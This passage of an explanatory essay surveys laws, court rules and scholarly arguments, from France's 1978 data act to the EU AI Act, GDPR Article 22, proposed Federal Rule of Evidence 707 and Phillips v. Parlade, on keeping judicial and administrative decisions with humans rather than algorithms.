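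This calculation assumes that she changes her mind because of the objection alone. During an investigation she can usually check it first, for example by requesting the phone records that helped to clear Trevis Williams. If the objection is groundless, she loses some time but keeps the right suspect. Jurors can't request records, so a groundless objection from a model at the end of a trial may lead them to acquit a guilty person, although criminal courts accept more wrongful acquittals in order to convict fewer innocent people.

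## Laws and court rules that keep the decision with a human, 1978 to 2026

Legislators have mostly required that a person make the decision, which is a simpler safeguard than better questions. France did this in 1978, four years after *Le Monde* exposed a plan, code-named SAFARI, to link the government's files on every citizen. The French data protection act has two rules for decisions that appraise someone's behaviour. A court may not base such a decision on automatic processing that profiles their personality. A government agency or a company may use the profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

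Under the rule for courts, a judge may not jail a man because a program rated his personality as dangerous, even if she has read his file and agrees with the program. A housing office could turn him away because of the same rating, provided an official had also considered something else. When France adapted the act to new European law, a parliamentary committee adopted Forteza's (2018) *Amendement n° CL104*, which kept this difference between courts and everyone else. Lanna (2026), in *France*, traces French regulation of public algorithms to the same act, which also lets people question whoever processes their data.

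The rule for courts is stricter than most later laws because it restricts recommendations as well as automated decisions. But it covers only profiles of personality, so it would probably not apply to a language model that drafts a ruling about a fall in a supermarket. It is unclear whether a score based on age and past convictions measures "personality".

Since 2019 it has also been a crime in France to use judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict how they rule. Humans still make the decisions, but outsiders can hardly find out which judges decide well.

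### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's general rule is closer to the one France wrote for agencies and companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits them. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can explain her side and contest the result. A separate directive for police and criminal courts contains a similar ban, which national laws can also lift if they provide safeguards.

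In Europe, the automatic fraud findings that MiDAS made in Michigan would have been decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency could try to avoid that classification by having a clerk approve every finding, but European data protection authorities say the approval counts only if the clerk has the authority and competence to change the result. They can check the clerk's job description fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether she ever thinks about a case.

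The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores of people's creditworthiness. One lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets. It argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan.

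In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, nobody would have had to give the applicant a full explanation, because the lender didn't know the formula and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making the decision. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company actually used their data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

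After SCHUFA, a recommendation can legally become a decision if other people draw "strongly" on it. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but not at another. The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", and the obvious measure, how often people follow the score, can be misleading.

Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 without seeing the score, the score changed about five decisions, but if they would have refused only 30, it changed about 65. A court that knows only the 95% refusal rate can't tell how many decisions the score changed. Wisconsin's judges, for example, agreed with the Public Safety Assessment almost as often when they had not seen its recommendation as when they had.

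De Cooman examines four disputes about Article 22 in light of the SCHUFA ruling. They include what counts as a decision when profiling has several stages and how much human control it takes before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

France's national family benefits fund scores households for the risk of overpayment and uses the scores to choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International (2024) and other organisations have challenged this before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, arguing, among other things, that the scoring produces automated decisions and breaches Article 22 of the GDPR. The fund can reply that an inspector still decides whether a family owes money. But the family has to hand over its bank statements because of the score, much as a face search determines whose photograph the police put in a line-up.

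### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the European Union, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk who stamps orders without opening the files would not be meaningfully involved. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

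The new definition is better, but the Act also permits far more automated decisions. The general ban now mainly covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it informs the person, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. The Act takes a similar approach to automated decisions by the police.

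These safeguards can work for a refused loan, which the applicant hears about at once and can dispute before much harm is done. They are weaker when the decision takes effect before the person knows of it. A right to demand human review would have been of little use to someone whose wages Michigan had already seized because of MiDAS.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software as well as the decisions people make with it. Makers of software for uses the Act classifies as high-risk must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. One of these uses is helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The Act treats software for arbitration similarly if the result has legal effects for the parties.

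The Act's clearest statement on AI judges is in a recital, part of the introduction that helps courts interpret the binding articles. The recital states that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The Act does not contain a plain ban on AI judges.

Software on the high-risk list can escape that status if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or only prepares for an assessment. Courts haven't tested these exemptions yet, but common tools would probably come out as follows:

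| What the software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling from the case file | High-risk |
| Finds and interprets the law for a pending case | High-risk |
| Simplifies the wording of a finished judgment | Exempt |
| Indexes or translates the parties' filings | Exempt |
| Removes names from judgments before publication | Not high-risk, because it is purely administrative |
| Scores a defendant's risk of reoffending | High-risk, because software that profiles people can't use the exemptions |

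Software that summarizes court filings is harder to classify. Summarizing looks like preparation, but a customer suing a supermarket may lose her case if the summary leaves out a photograph of the wet floor. Whether a summary materially influenced the outcome would depend on what it left out, but the maker has to classify the software before anyone has used it.

The software that Dominguez Braswell proposes, which prompts a judge with questions instead of drafting for her, may also be high-risk. One exemption covers programs that detect patterns in past decisions, but only if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The proposed software may not qualify, because it would raise such patterns while the judge is still deciding, in order to influence her. A court might therefore face the same paperwork for this software as for software that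 writes rulings.

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The court that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Osborne proposed a similar test for forensic laboratories, but she also asks for enough time, which the Act does not list separately.

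For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police. Even this may not be enough, since in Brandon Mayfield's case one FBI examiner verified another's mistake. The Act also forbids police to make a decision that harms someone based solely on such a match from recorded images, a legally binding version of the "lead only" policies of American police departments. The word "solely" again weakens the rule, because police can add a line-up, as they did in Detroit, and the decision then no longer rests on the match alone.

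Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before then. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to court software, and the second to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act has two gaps that matter for courts. First, it classifies software by the purpose its maker intended, so the maker of a general chatbot can say it was never intended for judges. A court that adopts the chatbot for rulings might take on the maker's duties, but a judge who opens it in a browser is unlikely to know this. Second, the Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a European version of MiDAS would probably not count as AI, although it could still violate Article 22.

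### Rules that courts have written for themselves

China's courts have invested heavily in AI, but in a December 2022 opinion the Supreme People's Court said that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference, remain responsible for their rulings, and can stop using AI at any time.

But the same opinion encourages courts to use AI to warn managers when a ruling deviates from the results of similar cases. A judge is free to ignore the software's suggestion, but she may have to explain a ruling that sets off such a warning, which can make some decisions harder for her than others.

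Elsewhere, courts have mostly tried to list which tasks a judge may give to AI. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, first published in December 2023 and updated since, accepts AI for summarising text, preparing presentations and writing emails, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for finding information that the judge can't verify. Yet legal research was the most common use in both the survey of American federal judges and the JudgeGPT trial.

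In India, the High Court of Kerala issued a stricter policy for the state's trial courts in July 2025. Judges and staff may use only approved tools, and may not use them to reach a finding or decide on an order or judgment. They must check translations and record each use, including the tool and how a person verified the result. Such a record, if filled in honestly, would have shown Judge Neals that his intern was using ChatGPT, but it would not show whether a judge had reached her own conclusion before reading the software's.

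Canada's Federal Court promised in December 2023 not to use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. This commitment is useful because the judges, who would save time by using AI, would not make the choice alone. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts also call for human oversight, but they are not binding. Neither is the ethical charter of CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The charter describes the machine learning of its time as statistical machines that build models from the past. That description fits D'Amato's regression well but a language model only partly.

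Most of these rules rely on judges to monitor their own compliance. The parties see the judgment but not any chat the judge had with an AI beforehand, so they will rarely know if the judge has broken a rule against letting AI decide.

### A machine's conclusion without an expert

Lawyers can challenge AI output if the other side presents it openly as evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert's opinion to show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable. An expert who uses DNA software therefore has to defend the software too. But a party could leave the expert out and call the technician who ran the software. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (reported in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*).

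A committee of judges and lawyers proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version it published in August 2025, "machine-generated" output offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion. After reading the public's comments, the committee revised the draft, which Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, prints in full. It now works like this:

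1. The rule applies if a party offers a product of AI without an expert and Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human witness.
2. The party must notify the other side early enough for it to respond.
3. The party must show that the output will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.
4. To show this, the party normally has to bring an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, other proof may do, such as validation tests with a low error rate.

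The judge would consider whether the training data represent the people involved and whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system in similar conditions. When a prosecutor offers a face match from a dark security video, for example, a test on images of similar quality, with separate error rates for each ethnic group, would help the judge much more than a test on passport photographs. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the committee would usually exclude that result unless such tests show that the system is rarely wrong.

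Critics attacked the published draft from opposite sides. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers might, for example, read a rule about machine output offered without an expert as permission to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger, since a court that admits such output now may not require any proof of reliability, and the revised draft normally requires an expert.

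Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the opposite worry, that the draft rule could cover ordinary evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Some commentators also feared that only rich litigants could afford the experts. That concern is valid, but without the rule, a poor defendant may have to pay for an expert to discredit software that nobody has shown to be reliable. The Justice Department, which voted against publishing the draft, thought Rule 702 already covered the problem.

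Narrowing the rule to "artificial intelligence" still left its scope unclear. The revised draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes satellite navigation. Experts who spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

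Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish its revised draft for further comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years away. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

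Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI output. The rule generally stops a witness from repeating someone else's statement to prove that it is true. Furman's report expresses doubt that the rule fits AI, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But hearsay law already deals with people who can't be cross-examined, such as the dead, by admitting their statements only in certain circumstances. Bellin argues that this framework suits AI surprisingly well.

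Neither proposal would cover most of the tools that matter to a defendant. The federal rules of evidence largely don't apply to arrest warrants, bail hearings or sentencing, so a court could use a face match or a risk score there without meeting Rule 707. They also don't govern a judge's use of a language model to draft a ruling. At trial, prosecutors can avoid the proposed requirements by using AI only to find a suspect. CRIM_AI's *Unpacking AI Evidence and (Re-)Defining Procedural Safeguards in Digital Investigations* calls this the "leads only" paradox. Because the software's output is technically not evidence, the case file may never mention it, and the defence may not know there is anything to challenge.

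### Phillips v. Parlade

In 2026, an American federal court faced the question of what happens if a judge lets AI decide. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself in his Nevada divorce, had filed five motions. Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that AI had missed it and that the judge had never looked, and he sued her.

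This is weak evidence, because a language model would probably recognise the heading in any typeface, and a hurried clerk or a simple text search could miss it. Berman (2026) notes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that nothing in the federal decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all.

Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act. On 12 August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute concerned a case before Parlade. Under her test, immunity depends on the kind of act, so the court did not need to find out who or what did the thinking.

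Navarro therefore left open whether Parlade used AI, whether a judge may hand a decision over to it, and whether doing so violates a litigant's constitutional right to a fair tribunal. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out in Reason that a litigant can still raise such an objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. An appeal may not help much, because appeal courts mostly ask whether a ruling was legally correct, and they might well uphold an AI's decision if it got the law right.

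### Arguments for a human decision

A human judge is accountable in ways that a program is not, because she can lose her post and the public knows whom to blame. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, thinks the stakes are higher for judges than for lawyers. Courts can punish lawyers who make mistakes with AI, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law", he is quoted as saying in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem. It’s a Crisis*, he accepts AI for checking citations and editing, but says it should never supply the reasoning.

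It also helps if the reasons for a decision belong to a person. When a judge writes that a tenant may stay because the landlord accepted his late rent for years, she commits herself to treating the next such tenant the same way, and lawyers will remind her if she doesn't. A model that produces the same sentence makes no commitment, and a new version may reason differently next month. In Spamann and Kloehn's experiment, the judges' written reasons did not mention the fact that seems to have influenced them. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because a judge can be wrong about her motives and still be bound by what she wrote.

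Mercy is harder for a machine to provide. A program can learn to give lighter sentences to people who look after a sick parent, but then it is applying a rule rather than showing mercy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison knows that she or her son could one day be sentenced too, which would not be true of a machine, however accurate it became.

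Courts depend on losers accepting the result, and people may not accept a machine's decision. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. Offering a hearing and an understandable decision partly offset the difference. This suggests that much of what people want from a human judge is a hearing and an explanation, which busy courts often fail to provide.

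### Arguments against a right to one

Before he wrote about Parlade's case, Volokh argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should judge an AI by its output. If a program diagnoses diseases as reliably as good doctors, patients should want its diagnoses, whether or not it "understands" medicine. To test an AI judge, he proposes that it and a group of human judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experienced lawyers then rates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the panel finds the AI's opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's, Volokh sees no reason in principle not to let it decide cases. He isn't much worried about whether an AI can show mercy, because a panel that values compassion will prefer opinions that show it.

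Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists accuracy, fidelity to the law, having no stake in the outcome and emotional discipline among the qualities we want in a judge. A machine could have all four, and GPT-5 followed the choice-of-law rules more faithfully than the federal judges did. This is a strong argument against the view that only a human could judge well.

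Volokh's contest is a poor test of accuracy, however, because a panel that reads only the opinions can't tell what they leave out. The ratings in the JudgeGPT trial had the same weakness. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection would also remain, even if the AI won every round of the contest.

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) asks what could justify such a right and tests four possible answers:

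- **Accuracy.** Where machines make fewer mistakes, a right to a human decision would mean more mistakes.
- **Participation and reasons.** People want to be heard and to get an explanation, but a machine's decision can come after a hearing, and many human decisions come without one.
- **Individual treatment.** A machine generalises from other people's cases, but so does a judge who treats a missed court date as a warning sign.
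- **Effects on others.** Automation may harm society more widely, but this depends on the system and does not justify a right against all of them.

Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". For the 24-year-old accused of burglary, this might mean proof that defendants rated at a 20% risk miss court about 20% of the time. Such proof could protect him better than a tired judge's decision would. But very few studies of risk scores check their calibration, so courts could not enforce this right today for most of the scores they use.

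His argument is strongest for bail, where judges mainly make predictions, some of which researchers can eventually check. It is weaker for sentencing. If nobody can establish the right length of a prison term, nobody can show that a machine is well calibrated to it, and who has the authority to choose matters more.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Most of the laws described here allow the use of algorithms but require a human to oversee them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and don't reliably notice when an algorithm is biased.

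The oversight rule may then do more harm than good. For example, an agency might want to introduce a risk score that the public distrusts. It calms critics by promising that an official will always have the final say. That promise lets the agency use the score without first showing that it works, even though nobody has shown that the official can catch its errors. If the score harms someone, the agency can blame the official for approving the result.

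In *State v. Loomis*, the court allowed judges to use a secret formula in sentencing partly because they remained free to disregard it. Courts could adopt draft rulings in a similar way, on the promise that a judge will review each one.

Green overstates how helpless people are, at least in court. Wisconsin's judges made fewer errors than the Public Safety Assessment would have made alone, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff were involved, though those cases may have differed in other ways. A bad system is probably better with a human involved than without one.

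Green would reply that agencies have a third choice, which is not to use the system. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that their oversight plan works in practice, and then to get public approval. A court that wanted AI to draft rulings would first have to test how well its judges catch faulty drafts, and publish the results.

This would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones, and small courts could hardly afford their own experiments. But they could share their findings, since many of them buy the same software. The AI Act requires less. Makers must design court software so that people can oversee it, but in most cases they assess for themselves whether they have succeeded.
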